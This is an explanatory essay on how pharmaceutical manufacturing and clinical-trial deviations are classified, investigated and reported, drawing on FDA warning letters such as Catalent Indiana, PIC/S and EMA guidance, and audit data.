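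If the operators reported the late filtration, the quality unit reviewed it and the company repaired the pump, an inspector may have no deficiency to classify for either product. If production staff filtered the protein late without telling the quality unit, the inspector could cite an unapproved deviation from instructions, even if every vial later passed its tests. If someone had written "eight hours" in the batch record to hide the delay, the inspector would classify the falsification as critical, even for the alcohol solution.

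## Investigation, correction and reporting in manufacturing

Suppose operators report that the broken pump delayed filtration of the protein solution. The company then has to deal with both the batch and the cause of the delay, and the deviation's class affects how much work most of the steps take.

### Recording the departure and holding the batch

Section 211.100(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires staff to document each production step as they perform it, and to record and justify any deviation from the written procedure. The wording was the same in July 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints American regulations. The duty covers deviations of any size, including one extra minute of stirring and the 14-hour wait. In Europe, staff usually record deviations in the batch record. Chapter 4 of the EU's GMP guide calls for this record to include notes on any special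 problems and a signed authorisation for each deviation, according to *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, an article on the GMP Compliance website.

Investigators can't make up for a poor record later. FDA's *Jabil Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the owner of a Maryland factory that fills sterile injections, describes a batch record that listed 12 interventions during filling, while other records showed about 200. In an intervention, an operator reaches into the filling area, for example to remove a fallen vial, and may let bacteria in. If that batch had made patients ill, an investigator using only the batch record would have missed more than nine in ten of the occasions when an operator could have contaminated it.

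The company then holds the batch. Section 211.192, reproduced in eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the quality unit to review and approve all of a batch's production records before release. The protein solution therefore has to stay in the factory until the unit has dealt with the entry, whatever the deviation's class. Holding the batch for the ordinary review may be enough for a minor deviation, but after a serious one the company should also stop using the pump for other products.

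Next, the quality unit classifies the deviation, using a scale like those of WHO or PIC/S. Managers can interfere at this stage. *Management circumvents Quality Department in Deviation Classification*, another GMP Compliance article, describes an FDA warning letter to Wittman Pharma, which the agency inspected in early 2024. After some of the company's tablets changed colour, management bypassed the quality unit and downgraded the deviations to "minor", which avoided the need for a root-cause analysis.

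### How far the investigation goes

Section 211.192 requires a thorough investigation of any "unexplained discrepancy", and of any failure by a batch or component to meet its specifications, without dividing them into severity classes. Read literally, it doesn't require an investigation of a deviation with an obvious and complete explanation, which the company only has to record and justify. The late filtration does need an investigation, because nobody yet knows why the pump failed.

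Under Chapter 1 of the EU guide, companies should apply an "appropriate level" of root-cause analysis. ICH Q10, the guideline on pharmaceutical quality systems, adds that the effort, formality and documentation should match the risk. A supervisor might therefore explain a minor deviation in a paragraph, while engineers and microbiologists might spend weeks investigating a critical one.

Suppose the engineers open the pump and find that a technician fitted the wrong seal when servicing it in March. Under section 211.192, the investigation must then extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that may be associated with the failure. The company needs to list everything the pump has handled since March and check whether other pumps have the same seal. A badly fitting seal might shed particles, so even batches that were filtered on time could have a problem that nobody has looked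 for.

Companies sometimes identify a cause but don't check whether it affected other batches. FDA's *CareFusion 213, LLC* (2026), a warning letter about a factory in Texas, discusses a complaint of black specks and possible mould on a sterile product. The company concluded that particles from the manufacturing environment were the most likely cause, but it didn't investigate other lots made under the same conditions or on the same equipment, which would also have been at risk if that explanation was right.

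Investigators also need to know what has happened before. After mould turned up on a filling line at Jabil's factory in June 2025, the company wrote in its report that nobody had ever isolated mould from that line's most protected zone. FDA pointed out that the factory had found the same mould on the same line in March 2024.

When an investigation can't find a definite cause, Chapter 1 allows a company to consider the most likely one. Jabil's factory recorded the cause as "undetermined" after a sterility test detected a fungus, and FDA judged this inadequate even though the company had rejected the batch. FDA's judgment is compatible with Chapter 1, because FDA objected that the company hadn't thoroughly examined how the fungus might have got in, for example through the ventilation, the movement of staff or poor disinfection. A company that had checked each route and still couldn't decide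 between two of them would have a much better case.

### Releasing a batch while the deviation is open

Suppose the laboratory finds that the levels of bacteria and endotoxins in the protein solution are within their limits. The company knows about the seal but needs three months to reorganise its spare parts so that nobody repeats the mistake. The deviation will stay open until then, and hospitals may need the medicine sooner.

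Richard O'Sullivan, an inspector at Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, told a forum for Qualified Persons in Dublin that a batch can be certified while a deviation is still open (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Question & Answers*). If the deviation could affect product quality, the company must have investigated enough to make a risk-based decision about the batch under Annex 16. Its records must also show that it assessed the impact before certification.

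O'Sullivan added that companies that keep manufacturing before the long-term correction is in place should take temporary measures to protect future batches from the same problem. In the pump example, the company could move the two types of seal to separate rooms and have a second person check each part number until the new system is ready.

Under this approach, a batch can be acceptable even if problems at the factory still need correcting, provided that someone has dealt with the immediate risk. O'Sullivan's conditions on investigation and assessment don't apply to deviations with no potential effect on quality.

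The MHRA Inspectorate does not allow certification under section 3 of Annex 16 without a root cause, so a batch whose deviation has only a "most likely" cause is harder to judge. Whether a probable cause is enough presumably depends on how strong the evidence is. A company might therefore complete an investigation that satisfies Chapter 1 and still be unable to certify the batch.

### Correcting the cause and checking the result

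Section 211.192 requires a written record of the investigation, including "the conclusions and followup", but doesn't expressly require the company to fix anything. A 2024 American rule for medical gases, reprinted by CustomsMobile, does require "appropriate corrective actions". The difference may not matter much in practice, because FDA cited section 211.192 when it criticised Jabil for closing mould investigations without adequate corrective and preventive action.

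In the EU, under Chapter 1, a company should identify and take corrective or preventive action in response to an investigation, then monitor whether the action worked. For the pump, the company could inspect every seal fitted over the next six months and count any further early failures. It helps to decide beforehand what result would count as success, because a lack of reported problems may only mean that nobody looked.

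A company shouldn't close a deviation merely because it has promised further action. CareFusion ended its investigation of the black specks by stating that it had opened a project to investigate them further. FDA found no evidence that the project had started.

The regular review of each product should cover the investigations of significant deviations and whether the corrective and preventive actions worked. It doesn't have to include minor deviations, so a company that wants to know whether they are accumulating needs another way to track them.

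### When the authorities have to know

The severity class has little direct effect on whether an American company must report a manufacturing problem to FDA. Whether the product has left the company matters more. If the company destroys a dangerously contaminated batch before distributing it, neither of the two main reporting rules applies, even if the deviation was critical.

The first rule, section 314.81(b)(1), covers medicines approved through ordinary drug applications. As set out in eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, the company that holds the approval must send FDA a field alert report within three working days of receiving certain information about a distributed product. The rule covers:

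- any incident in which the product or its label is mistaken for, or applied to, another article
- bacterial contamination
- a significant chemical, physical or other change or deterioration
- failure of a distributed batch to meet its approved specification

The company may telephone first and follow up in writing. FDA describes these reports as an "early warning system". Three days is rarely long enough to find a root cause, so the company usually has to report the problem before it can explain it.

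The second rule, section 600.14, covers licensed biological products. Under FDA's guidance on the rule, the manufacturer should report an event in manufacturing, storage or distribution that may affect the safety, purity or potency of a distributed product. It should do so as soon as possible, and at most 45 calendar days after discovering information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The licence holder still has to report if a contractor performed the step while the product was under the licence holder's control. Licence holders must also have a procedure for learning about their contractors' deviations, a requirement reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Reporting of biological product deviations by licensed manufacturers*.

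Suppose the company had discovered both late filtrations only after the vials reached hospitals. The protein solution is a biological product, and the long wait might have raised its endotoxin levels, so the company would probably have to report the late filtration. The alcohol-based drug would come under the field alert rule, which doesn't list late filtration, so the company would have to report only if it learned of a problem with the drug itself, such as a failed test on stored vials. The rule for biological products can therefore require a report at an earlier stage, although it gives the company much more time to submit one.

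In Europe, whether a company must notify the authorities depends partly on the Qualified Person's judgement about the batch. The MHRA Inspectorate explained in 2016 that manufacturers and importers have to report quality problems, such as a failure to comply with the marketing authorisation. But Chapter 8 of the EU guide makes an exception when the noncompliance meets the Annex 16 conditions for unexpected deviations. If the late protein batch meets those conditions, the company doesn't need to notify the authorities.

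This exception spares the authorities many notices about harmless faults. But if a company wrongly decides that the risk was negligible, regulators may not find out until an inspector reads the file.

### Hair in vials at Catalent Indiana

Catalent Indiana, which makes sterile medicines for other drug companies at a factory in Bloomington, Indiana, recorded deviations for years without dealing with them properly. From August 2023, it recorded more than 20 in which staff found mammalian hair in or around the stoppers, sometimes touching the drug. Novo Nordisk bought the factory after the contamination had begun. FDA inspected it in June and July 2025 and set out its conclusions in a warning letter dated 20 November, *Catalent Indiana, LLC* (2025).

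The agency found that the company had started its investigations late and had missed the trend, partly because its procedures limited the search terms and the period searched. The observations that inspectors left at the end of their visit, which are not final agency findings, give more detail (FDA, 2025). In January 2024, the company opened a deviation after releasing a lot without identifying two unusual particles. It identified one as cat hair and never examined the other. When it investigated another hair in April 2025, it searched only stopper-related deviations going back to April 2024, so it could not have found the cat hair.

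The company eventually identified its stopper suppliers as the likely source of the hair. In July 2024 it recognised that stoppers might be contributing, but it didn't begin enhanced sampling of incoming stoppers until May 2025, and then for only one supplier. FDA acknowledged that the company had worked with its suppliers to reduce the problem.

Meanwhile, staff tried to remove the contaminated vials from each affected batch, and the quality unit released the rest. Customers continued to find hair. The company argued that the product was unaffected because it had passed sterility and endotoxin tests, but those tests don't detect hair. FDA generally considers a product containing such hair adulterated, meaning it can't legally be sold, and warned that the hair could also indicate microbial contamination.

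The company's severity categories also made the problem harder to see. The company limited the total number of critical, major and minor defects found during visual inspection, but not the number of each type, such as hair or glass. Hair could therefore become more common without its category exceeding the limit, as long as other defects became rarer. The company promised to set limits for each type, but FDA still wanted to know how it would respond when it found foreign matter in a batch.

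A separate finding concerned media fills, rehearsals in which a factory fills containers with nutrient broth to check that its process keeps bacteria out. The company had abandoned more than five since November 2023. In two cases, one involving a foreign particle and the other a stopper problem, it didn't open a deviation, although its own procedures required one. During the inspection it opened a single record for both omissions. FDA objected that this undercounted the failures to follow procedure. The company replied that the repeat media fills had passed and no customer's batch was affected, but it gave no root cause to justify abandoning the originals.

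FDA gave the company 15 working days to respond. It demanded an independent assessment of the whole system for investigating complaints, deviations and failures, a plan to repair that system, and a separate independent assessment of the CAPA programme. The company also had to review its investigations into the hair and commission an independent review of the abandoned rehearsals to identify the particle and establish whether it was connected to the hair. FDA also wanted a retrospective review of complaints from all customers. Recalls had already begun after a conference call in September, when FDA told the company that the products containing hair were adulterated.

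The factory had already failed to identify a root cause for 171 of the about 194 deviations it recorded in the two years to October 2023, according to a Reuters report cited in Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA slaps Novo Nordisk with warning letter over former Catalent site in Indiana* (2025).

The factory's problems also affected at least one drug that was not yet on sale. According to Fierce Pharma's *Scholar Rock ditches Novo's legacy Catalent plant in FDA refiling of SMA drug* (2026), they led FDA to turn down Scholar Rock's first application for a drug against spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The company applied again in March 2026 and listed a second factory as well. FDA then classified its April 2026 inspection of the Indiana site as "Official Action Indicated", its most serious outcome, and Scholar Rock (2026) announced that it would remove the site from the application.

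A European Qualified Person who receives medicines from a factory with such problems doesn't automatically have to reject them. O'Sullivan advises assessing the risk case by case, which may mean looking for another manufacturer, reviewing more of each batch's documents or stationing someone in the factory.

### Human error and retraining

The main criticism of deviation investigations is that they often stop at "human error" and end with retraining. In the pump example, the company could truthfully write that a technician had fitted the wrong seal, retrain him and close the file that afternoon, without spending money or interrupting production. But if the two seals look alike and sit in neighbouring bins, the next technician could easily make the same mistake.

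Inspectors at Catalent Indiana found that, after bacteria turned up on a filling head, the company named "man / operator error" as a contributing cause but documented no interviews with operators and no action to address the error. They also found that the company had blamed a failed purity test on "man" without scientific support.

Another of the factory's investigations shows why interviews are useful. Some syringes had plungers that weren't properly seated, and the company blamed a lack of instructions for putting syringes into trays. Operators said they had long known about the problem and had worked out their own ways of packing the syringes to avoid it. According to the inspectors, the company did not formally evaluate these methods. A new operator might then damage syringes and appear careless because nobody had written down what the experienced staff knew.

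European regulators address the criticism in Chapter 1, which requires a company that suspects or identifies human error to justify that conclusion and take care not to overlook faults in the process, procedures or system. Human error can still be a cause. If nobody had shown the technician how to tell the seals apart, training might be part of the solution, though the company should also ask why it let an untrained person service the pump.

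FDA has scrutinized companies' claims of human error mostly through enforcement. *FDA continues to take Root Cause Analysis and CAPA very seriously*, an article on a GMP Compliance website, reports that the agency rejected "sampling error by the technician" as an explanation for failed tests because the company hadn't supported it scientifically. In the CareFusion case, FDA demanded an independent review of three years of complaint investigations. The reviewers had to assess the strength of the evidence wherever the company had attributed a complaint to something outside its control, such as user error.

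In its letters to both Jabil and CareFusion, FDA also warned that "procedural updates and training alone" do not address the systemic failures behind poor investigations. The warning concerned the quality unit's failure to notice deficient investigations rather than mistakes on the production line, but the reasoning applies to both. CareFusion had promised to revise its complaint procedures and train its investigators better, but it hadn't adequately explained how its quality unit had failed to oversee so many investigations.

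FDA sends warning letters to companies with significant violations, so the letters can't show how common the problem is. They also can't fully solve it, because the company usually decides for itself whether it has looked hard enough for a fault in the system, and the managers who approve that decision may be responsible for the system. FDA's demands for independent assessments partly address this conflict of interest, but FDA makes them only after a bad inspection.

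## How repetition, grouping and falsification raise the class

A single hair on a stopper at Catalent Indiana could have been an accident, but repeated finds pointed to a fault in the stopper supply, whether or not any hair hurt a patient. Regulators reason similarly when they grade departures. They may treat a departure as more serious than its own effects would justify because it keeps happening, because it belongs with other faults of the same kind, or because someone has falsified a record.

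### Repeated deviations in trials

Suppose staff at a well-run trial site forget a routine blood test at one visit in a hundred. The chance of forgetting five or more in 50 visits is about one in 7,000. A monitor who finds five missing tests should therefore suspect a common cause, such as a new nurse who never received the visit checklist. All five omissions may be harmless, but the same cause could affect a test that matters.

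This is a good reason for the root-cause analysis that FDA recommends when similar deviations recur. The agency says a high number of deviations at one site may mean the site needs more staff or training. It wants the sponsor to consider closing a site only if, after attempts to fix the problem, the site still can't meet GCP standards, follow the protocol or deal with recurring important deviations.

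Repetition can also make the combined effect worse, which is one reason FDA advises reclassifying deviations when their types and numbers warrant it. A sponsor loses almost no information if one participant's weight is missing, but if a third of the weights are missing, it may be unable to tell whether the drug causes weight loss.

Where departures occur matters as well as how many there are. Thirty missing weight measurements at one site suggest a problem with that site, while one at each of 30 sites suggests a problem with the protocol or the sponsor's training. According to EMA's *Points to consider on GCP inspection findings and the benefit-risk balance* (2012), finding the same fault at two sites, preferably in different countries, greatly increases the probability of a general problem. Leaving the inspected sites out of the analysis often doesn't help, because inspectors normally visit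 only two or three and nobody knows whether the others have the same fault.

EMA classifies persistent or systematic noncompliance as a serious breach if it is likely to significantly affect participants or the data. MHRA has a similar rule. Repetition alone isn't enough under either rule, so a site that often holds routine visits a day late wouldn't normally be in serious breach.

In one example that both regulators describe, the protocol required investigators to reduce or stop a drug if blood tests showed a rising risk of clots. Over a year, one site failed to do this for several participants, even after a monitor pointed out the first two failures. No participant in the example had a clot, but the failures put participants at higher risk and showed that the site would not reliably act on a warning.

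A failed remedy can count against a sponsor in the same way. In one of EMA's examples, a single incident with an expired drug led to a CAPA plan. Faults in the computer system that manages drug supplies then caused sites in several trials to hand out expired drugs and run short of stock. EMA considers this a serious breach, partly because the problem continued despite the plan.

But frequent errors don't always undermine a trial's conclusion. If nurses at many sites measure blood pressure carelessly, but equally so for both treatments, the errors mostly make the difference between the two groups harder to detect. EMA considers such errors relatively unproblematic if the trial has still shown that the new drug is better. They are harder to interpret in a trial meant to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, because they could hide a real disadvantage. Fewer errors could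 do more damage in either kind of trial if they all favoured the new drug.

### Repetition in manufacturing

In its 2009 reflection paper on minor deviations, EMA treated recurrent departures from the registered process as changes, even if each was minor, and considered a variation to the marketing authorisation necessary. If a company has registered a mixing time of ten minutes but keeps mixing for twelve, twelve minutes is its real process, and the regulator has never assessed it. The company then needs approval for the longer time rather than another explanation of why the deviation happened, even though recurrence doesn't make any batch more dangerous.

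The test under Annex 16 is when the company discovered the departure. The older approach still has some appeal, though, because a company that repeatedly treats the same small departure as a new discovery probably hasn't corrected its cause.

TGA can raise the class of a deficiency that a previous inspection identified if the company hasn't corrected it by the follow-up inspection. Health Canada's *Risk classification guide for observations related to inspections of clinical trials* lets inspectors do the same for repeat observations at trial sites.

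PIC/S's *Guidance on Classification of GMP Deficiencies* (2019), the inspectors' guide to critical, major and other deficiencies, is more restrictive. It counts a deficiency as a repeat only if the company failed to make appropriate corrections after the earlier inspection. Even then, a higher class needs further justification, such as a serious failure of the quality system to find or address the root cause, or an unreasonable delay in correcting it. Inspectors should also understand why the problem came back.

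Suppose an inspector finds two unlabelled cleaning buckets in 2024 and two more in 2026. If the company did nothing after the first visit, it may be unable to correct its faults, and the inspector has grounds to consider a higher class. If the company fixed the original problem but a new supplier's labels came off in the wash, the second finding looks like a repeat but has a different cause.

### Five small findings and one major deficiency

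Several related "other" deficiencies can together count as a major one, and several related deficiencies can together count as a critical one even if none is critical alone. The EU's inspection report format, *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspection report*, has the same rule for major deficiencies.

For example, an inspector visiting a tablet factory might find that:

- the cleaning instructions beside one machine are an old version
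- an operator's training record refers to another old version
- staff made one batch from last year's copy of the batch record
- the list of current procedures gives the wrong date for one of them
- the laboratory still keeps a withdrawn test method in its folder

In each case the old and new versions differ only in layout, so nobody cleaned, made or tested anything incorrectly. The inspector could reasonably class each finding as "other". Together, though, the findings suggest that the company can't reliably get current instructions to the people who need them. The next revision might change a drying temperature, and operators could keep using the old one. The inspector can report the findings as a single major deficiency in document control, because the definition of "major" includes failing to ensure that a required control works.

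Under PIC/S guidance, every issue in a group must support or relate to the core deficiency, the combined deficiency must meet the definition of the higher class, and the inspector should explain the grouping in the report. An inspector couldn't combine an old instruction, a flickering corridor light, a late complaint reply, a missing initial and a torn glove simply because there were five of them.

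The one-level limit also applies to grouping, so the five document faults could together become a major deficiency but shouldn't become a critical one. The definition of "critical" is slightly less clear, because it refers to "several related deficiencies" without specifying their original class, but it would still require a risk of harm that outdated page layouts don't create.

Without these limits, most factories could end up with a major deficiency. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice analysis of regulatory inspection findings in the centralised procedure* reports that 435 inspections between 1995 and 2005 found 9,465 deficiencies, of which 8,283 were "other", an average of about 19 "other" deficiencies per inspection. If inspectors could add up unrelated faults, readers would learn little from a "major" classification except that the inspector had been thorough.

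EMA advises that in trials too, several findings that each have little effect on the assessment of a medicine can together indicate poor data quality, and are then likely to become significant. The class also affects whether a response is needed. Under EMA's *Procedure for reporting of GCP inspections* (2017), the sponsor or site normally has to respond to each major or critical finding, with a CAPA plan if applicable, but usually doesn't have to respond to minor ones.

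### Falsified records in factories

Unlike repetition and grouping, falsification can raise the class with a single instance. PIC/S classifies fraud, misrepresentation and falsification of products or data as critical, whether or not they put a patient at risk.

The best explanation of why falsification raises the class is in PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), which stresses that inspectors must be able to rely fully on a company's records. An inspector who spends one week a year in a factory knows about the other 51 weeks mostly from paperwork. If an operator records a dryer temperature without checking it, the inspector can no longer assume that the operator's other entries are true, including those for batches that patients have already taken.

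The 2021 guidance also makes the rule less absolute than it first appears. Its examples include falsified data in all three classes:

| What the inspector finds | Suggested class |
|---|---|
| Staff reported a desired result in place of a failed quality control test | Critical |
| Falsification is so widespread that nobody can trust the site's medicines | Critical |
| Staff altered passing results to show a better trend | Major |
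| Staff reported a desired result in place of a failing one, but not for a quality control test or critical parameter | Major |
| One person manipulated non-critical data in an otherwise acceptable system | Other |

PIC/S introduces these classes as guidance on bad practice and weak controls, "notwithstanding" the rule that fraud is critical. Some conflict remains, because altering passing results to improve a trend is falsification in any ordinary sense. An inspector could classify it as critical under the 2019 guidance or major under the 2021 examples, and neither document is binding.

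The same problem affects the false entry of "eight hours" in the alcohol solution's batch record. The entry is critical under the 2019 guidance, but the 2021 examples would support classifying it as major if the company had good reason not to consider the holding time a critical parameter.

The lower classes make sense if they mainly reflect how much else the inspector can still believe. PIC/S wants inspectors to form an overall picture and decide whether the failure affects the whole company or only a limited area. One clerk who invents humidity readings for a warehouse of empty boxes may reveal little about the laboratory, but a laboratory that replaces failed results casts doubt on every batch it has passed.

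For the same reason, a company that finds significant falsification must do more than correct the false entry. PIC/S expects it to investigate which products, batches and dates may be affected and to justify where it stopped looking. It should interview current employees and, where possible, former ones, perhaps through an outside investigator. It also needs to assess the risk from medicines already sold, check the data it has submitted to regulators and report whether the people responsible can still influence such data.

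### Suspected fraud in trials

European and British regulators both want to hear about suspected fraud in trials, but they disagree about whether it legally counts as a serious breach. In its 2017 draft guideline, EMA expected sponsors to report only "confirmed instances" as serious breaches. The final version extended this to "all concerns about potential cases", which is still what EMA expects.

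The only reason EMA gives is the "special nature" of fraud, but one of its examples suggests why it didn't want sponsors to wait for proof. A sponsor had found problems with consent at a site, then suspected fraud in how the site recruited participants and obtained consent. One of the studies involved children. The evidence wasn't conclusive when the sponsor reported its suspicion, but the case later led to legal action. Waiting could have left more children in the care of people who may not have obtained proper consent.

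EMA's expectation still fits awkwardly with Article 52, which covers only breaches likely to have a significant effect. A sponsor that suspects someone of inventing one unimportant measurement could argue that the law doesn't require a report.

MHRA accepts that argument for British trials. Fraud is a serious breach if it is likely to have a significant effect on participants or the trial's scientific value. Otherwise the law doesn't require sponsors to report it, but MHRA recommends that UK sponsors do, because fraud with little effect on one trial may have affected other trials or participants that a single sponsor might not know about. In one case, a member of an NHS trust's trial team forged prescriptions and other documents, which affected several trials run by different sponsors.

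MHRA sets a higher threshold for fraud abroad, asking for a serious breach notice only if the fraud is likely to significantly affect participants in the UK or the trial's overall scientific value.

A false report could damage an innocent investigator, so sponsors have some reason to be cautious. But an early report needn't accuse anyone. The sponsor can describe what it has found and what it doesn't yet know, and continue investigating.

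### A harmless lie and a harmful mistake

In all these rules, regulators treat a departure as evidence about the system or person behind it. Five missed tests suggest that the site has a faulty routine, five outdated documents suggest poor document control, and one false entry suggests that others may be false. The class therefore reflects both the departure's effects and what else may have gone wrong.

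A harmless falsified record tests this explanation. Suppose a nurse forgets to measure a participant's blood pressure and writes "128/80", the reading from the previous visit. The drug doesn't affect blood pressure, the participant is well and the statisticians won't use the figure. If the nurse had left the space blank, the missed measurement would have been a trivial deviation. Because she recorded a false reading, EMA would expect a report if the sponsor suspected fraud, and MHRA would recommend one.

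Falsification is classed higher because the nurse may have recorded 400 other measurements, and the sponsor no longer knows which of them to trust. Harm can't explain the difference, since the true measurement is missing either way. EMA goes further in its 2012 paper, advising that data from fraudulent investigators are generally unreliable and that sponsors should exclude such data from the primary analyses.

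One of MHRA's cases comes even closer to isolating the effect of intent. A sponsor found that a site had reused data from earlier time points at later ones. This looked like fraud, but the sponsor investigated and concluded that it was a genuine error. MHRA agreed that this was not a serious breach, but added that if the site had committed fraud that affected the integrity of the data, the sponsor would have missed the seven-day reporting deadline. The copied numbers would have been the same either way, but someone who invents data may have done so anywhere, whereas honest copying errors can be confined to a few entries.

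The explanation works less well for an honest mistake that causes harm. Suppose a pharmacist misreads a label and a participant receives ten times the intended dose. The pharmacist reports the error within an hour, but the participant spends a week in hospital. Both regulators would consider this a serious breach even if the labels were clear, the training was good and nobody had made the mistake before. The error may reveal little about the pharmacist or the site, so its class has to rest on the harm. Either harm or evidence of a wider problem can therefore be enough for a high class.

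Regulators still look for a wider problem after an honest mistake. The EMA wants the sponsor to assess whether a serious breach resulted from genuine human error, a lack of training or a failure to follow a procedure. Knowing the cause helps the sponsor choose a remedy and decide whether other participants are at risk, but none of these causes makes an overdose less serious.

Honest errors can also do more scientific damage than fraud. EMA warns that statistical programming errors can produce completely false conclusions, and inspectors often find them hard to detect. By contrast, if a dishonest investigator contributed three of a trial's 1,000 participants, the sponsor may be able to exclude them with little effect on the result.

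Blame probably plays some part too. PIC/S advises inspectorates choosing an enforcement measure to consider whether the manufacturer acted with "indifference or premeditation". Either could be evidence of how the manufacturer will behave in future, but both are also common reasons for punishing someone more severely.

Classifying a false entry as more serious than the harmless deviation it conceals makes it riskier for staff to hide the deviation. However, fear of punishment can also discourage people from admitting to a false entry they have already made. PIC/S therefore advises regulators to keep their response proportionate to the public health risk when a company investigating its records discloses further failures.

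## How consistently departures are classified and reported

An inspector can treat a repeated fault as more serious only if someone recorded it the first time. The grades also depend on people judging similar events alike. Most published evidence on both points comes from clinical trials, because factories rarely publish their deviation records.

### How many deviations a trial has

The usual benchmarks come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Quantifying Protocol Deviation Experience by Clinical Phase* (2022), the centre collected data on 187 protocols from 20 drug companies and contract research organisations, which run trials for sponsors. The protocols received final approval between 2013 and 2018, and the trials finished before the pandemic.

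Phase I trials are small early tests, mostly of safety. Phase II trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase III trials test it in larger groups. CenterWatch's *No end in sight for trial complexity, CSDD report reveals* gives the averages for each:

| Phase | Deviations per trial | Participants affected |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.7 | 15.3 per cent |
| II | 75.3 | 30 per cent |
| III | 118.5 | 32.8 per cent |

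The number of protocol deviations varied widely between trials. The standard deviation was 1.7 to 2.0 times the average, so in phase III, where the average was 118.5 deviations, it was probably at least 200. No trial can have fewer than zero deviations, so a few trials with many hundreds must have pulled the average up. Most phase III trials probably had fewer than 118.5, so a sponsor whose trial had 60 can't conclude much from being below average.

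Cancer trials in phases II and III averaged 108.8 deviations, compared with 91.9 in other trials, a gap of almost 20 per cent. Ken Getz, director of the Tufts centre, puts the gap at 30 per cent in *Doubling Down on Protocol Amendments and Deviations*, which appears to describe the same study. Even the benchmarks therefore need some caution. Tufts found more deviations in trials that measured more outcomes, required more procedures per visit, or used more sites and countries.

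Newer figures are much higher. Pivotal trials, the ones a sponsor mainly relies on for approval, averaged 104 deviations in 2015 and 119 in 2020, according to slides Getz presented in May 2025. CTTI, a partnership that FDA and Duke University founded to improve trials, included the slides in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025). Clinical Leader's *Endpoints, Procedures, And Deviations Are On The Rise* (2026) reported that the average had more than doubled over the decade, which implies more than 208 deviations per trial. Most of the increase must have come after 2020.

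Staff haven't necessarily become more careless, because trials also grew. Over the same decade, the average pivotal phase III trial went from 597 participants to 737, and from 187 procedures to 301. If deviations had exactly doubled, the number per participant would have risen by about 62 per cent, close to the 61 per cent rise in procedures. The chance of a deviation in any one procedure may therefore have changed much less than the total number of deviations. Companies may also have become better at recording deviations. Getz told Clinical Leader that they had historically not captured the data well.

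### Different ways of counting

The Tufts averages look low beside counts from individual sites. In 2015, the average pivotal trial had 104 deviations and 65 sites, or fewer than two deviations per site. *A retrospective audit to analyze protocol deviations* (Parida, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) found 526 deviations in 21 completed trials at one department of a Mumbai hospital, or about 25 per trial. It attributed 205 to the pandemic, but the rest still come to about 15 per trial.

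A large HIV vaccine trial also recorded many more deviations than the Tufts average. *Data quality in an HIV vaccine efficacy clinical trial in South Africa* reports 4,074 deviations among 5,407 participants at 14 sites, or 75 for every 100 people enrolled. The Tufts figures for 2015 work out to about 17 per 100.

The differences are so large that the people recording deviations were probably not all counting the same things. A sponsor that logs every late blood sample will record far more deviations than one that logs only the samples that came too late to use. Some sites and trials also go worse than others, and the Mumbai department and the HIV trial may not be typical.

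The protocol's own rules can have a similar effect. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Clinical Trials* describes 4,805 deviations that sites in an American cancer research network reported between January 2020 and June 2022. In 2,167 of them, staff used a telephone or video visit. If the protocols had allowed remote visits, the total would have been 2,638, with no change in how anyone was treated.

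### Two audits at one hospital

Parida and colleagues graded 14.8 per cent of the deviations in their audit as major. *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues, 2016), an earlier audit at the same hospital, covered 447 deviations that investigators had reported to the ethics committee between January 2011 and August 2014. Of these, 73 per cent were major.

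Parida and colleagues think the difference probably arose because the ethics committee saw deviations across the whole institution, while they saw only those in their own department's trials. That could explain much of the difference, especially if investigators elsewhere mostly reported the worst cases. The pandemic can't explain the gap, because even if all 205 pandemic deviations were minor, at most 24 per cent of the others were major.

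The grading rules may matter too. Parida and colleagues classed a deviation as minor if it was insignificant or if nobody could have controlled it, which mixes severity with cause. During lockdown, for example, staff failed to collect 22 samples, and the laboratory couldn't analyse another ten because cancelled flights had left it short of chemicals. If one of those samples was meant to check for liver damage from a drug, its absence could be an important deviation under the ICH definition, which doesn't depend on fault. Under Parida and colleagues' rule, a reviewer could still call it minor.

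Four of the Mumbai researchers assessed the data independently and settled disputes by consensus. They acknowledge that the grading was somewhat subjective but don't report how often they initially disagreed. Without that figure, or the same people regrading both sets, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 14.8 and 73 per cent reflects real differences in the deviations.

### When two experts read the same deviation

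A better test is to give several people the same deviations and compare their answers before they confer. Three Roche employees, Zou, Popko and Gaudio (2025), did this for a narrower question than severity in *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations*. They asked two senior quality specialists whether each of 309 deviations from the company's cancer trials concerned the assessment of disease progression (whether a patient's cancer had got worse). The specialists could answer yes, no or maybe.

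The reviewers disagreed on 20 per cent of the deviations, and individual reviewers contradicted their own judgements in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

Some of the specialists' 80 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. After they had settled their differences, the final labels were 44 yes, 60 maybe and 205 no. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about half the time, so the specialists covered roughly 60 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which researchers often describe as moderate. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each specialist used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final set.

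Two reviewers should nearly always agree on the severity of a missed heart tracing if the protocol already lists it as important, but if they have to decide whether harm is "likely", they may disagree more often than Roche's specialists did.

Overall agreement would also be a poor measure of how well people recognise the most serious deviations, because these are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 reports and each calls two critical, but they choose different ones. They agree on 96 of the 100 reports but not on any critical deviation. A useful study of severity would have to report agreement on the most serious class separately.

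### What goes unreported

A deviation can't be graded until someone notices it. In the HIV vaccine trial, sites took a median of 31 days to notice a deviation, and in a quarter of cases they took 146 days or more. Because the seven-day deadlines for reporting serious breaches start only when the sponsor learns of the breach, a sponsor could meet them and still notify the authorities five months after it happened.

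Some sites report almost nothing. In Jalgaonkar and colleagues' audit, the ethics committee had received 1,387 studies, but only 73 of them produced any deviation reports. The 126 studies sponsored by drug companies accounted for 402 of the 447 deviations, and the other 1,261 studies accounted for 45.

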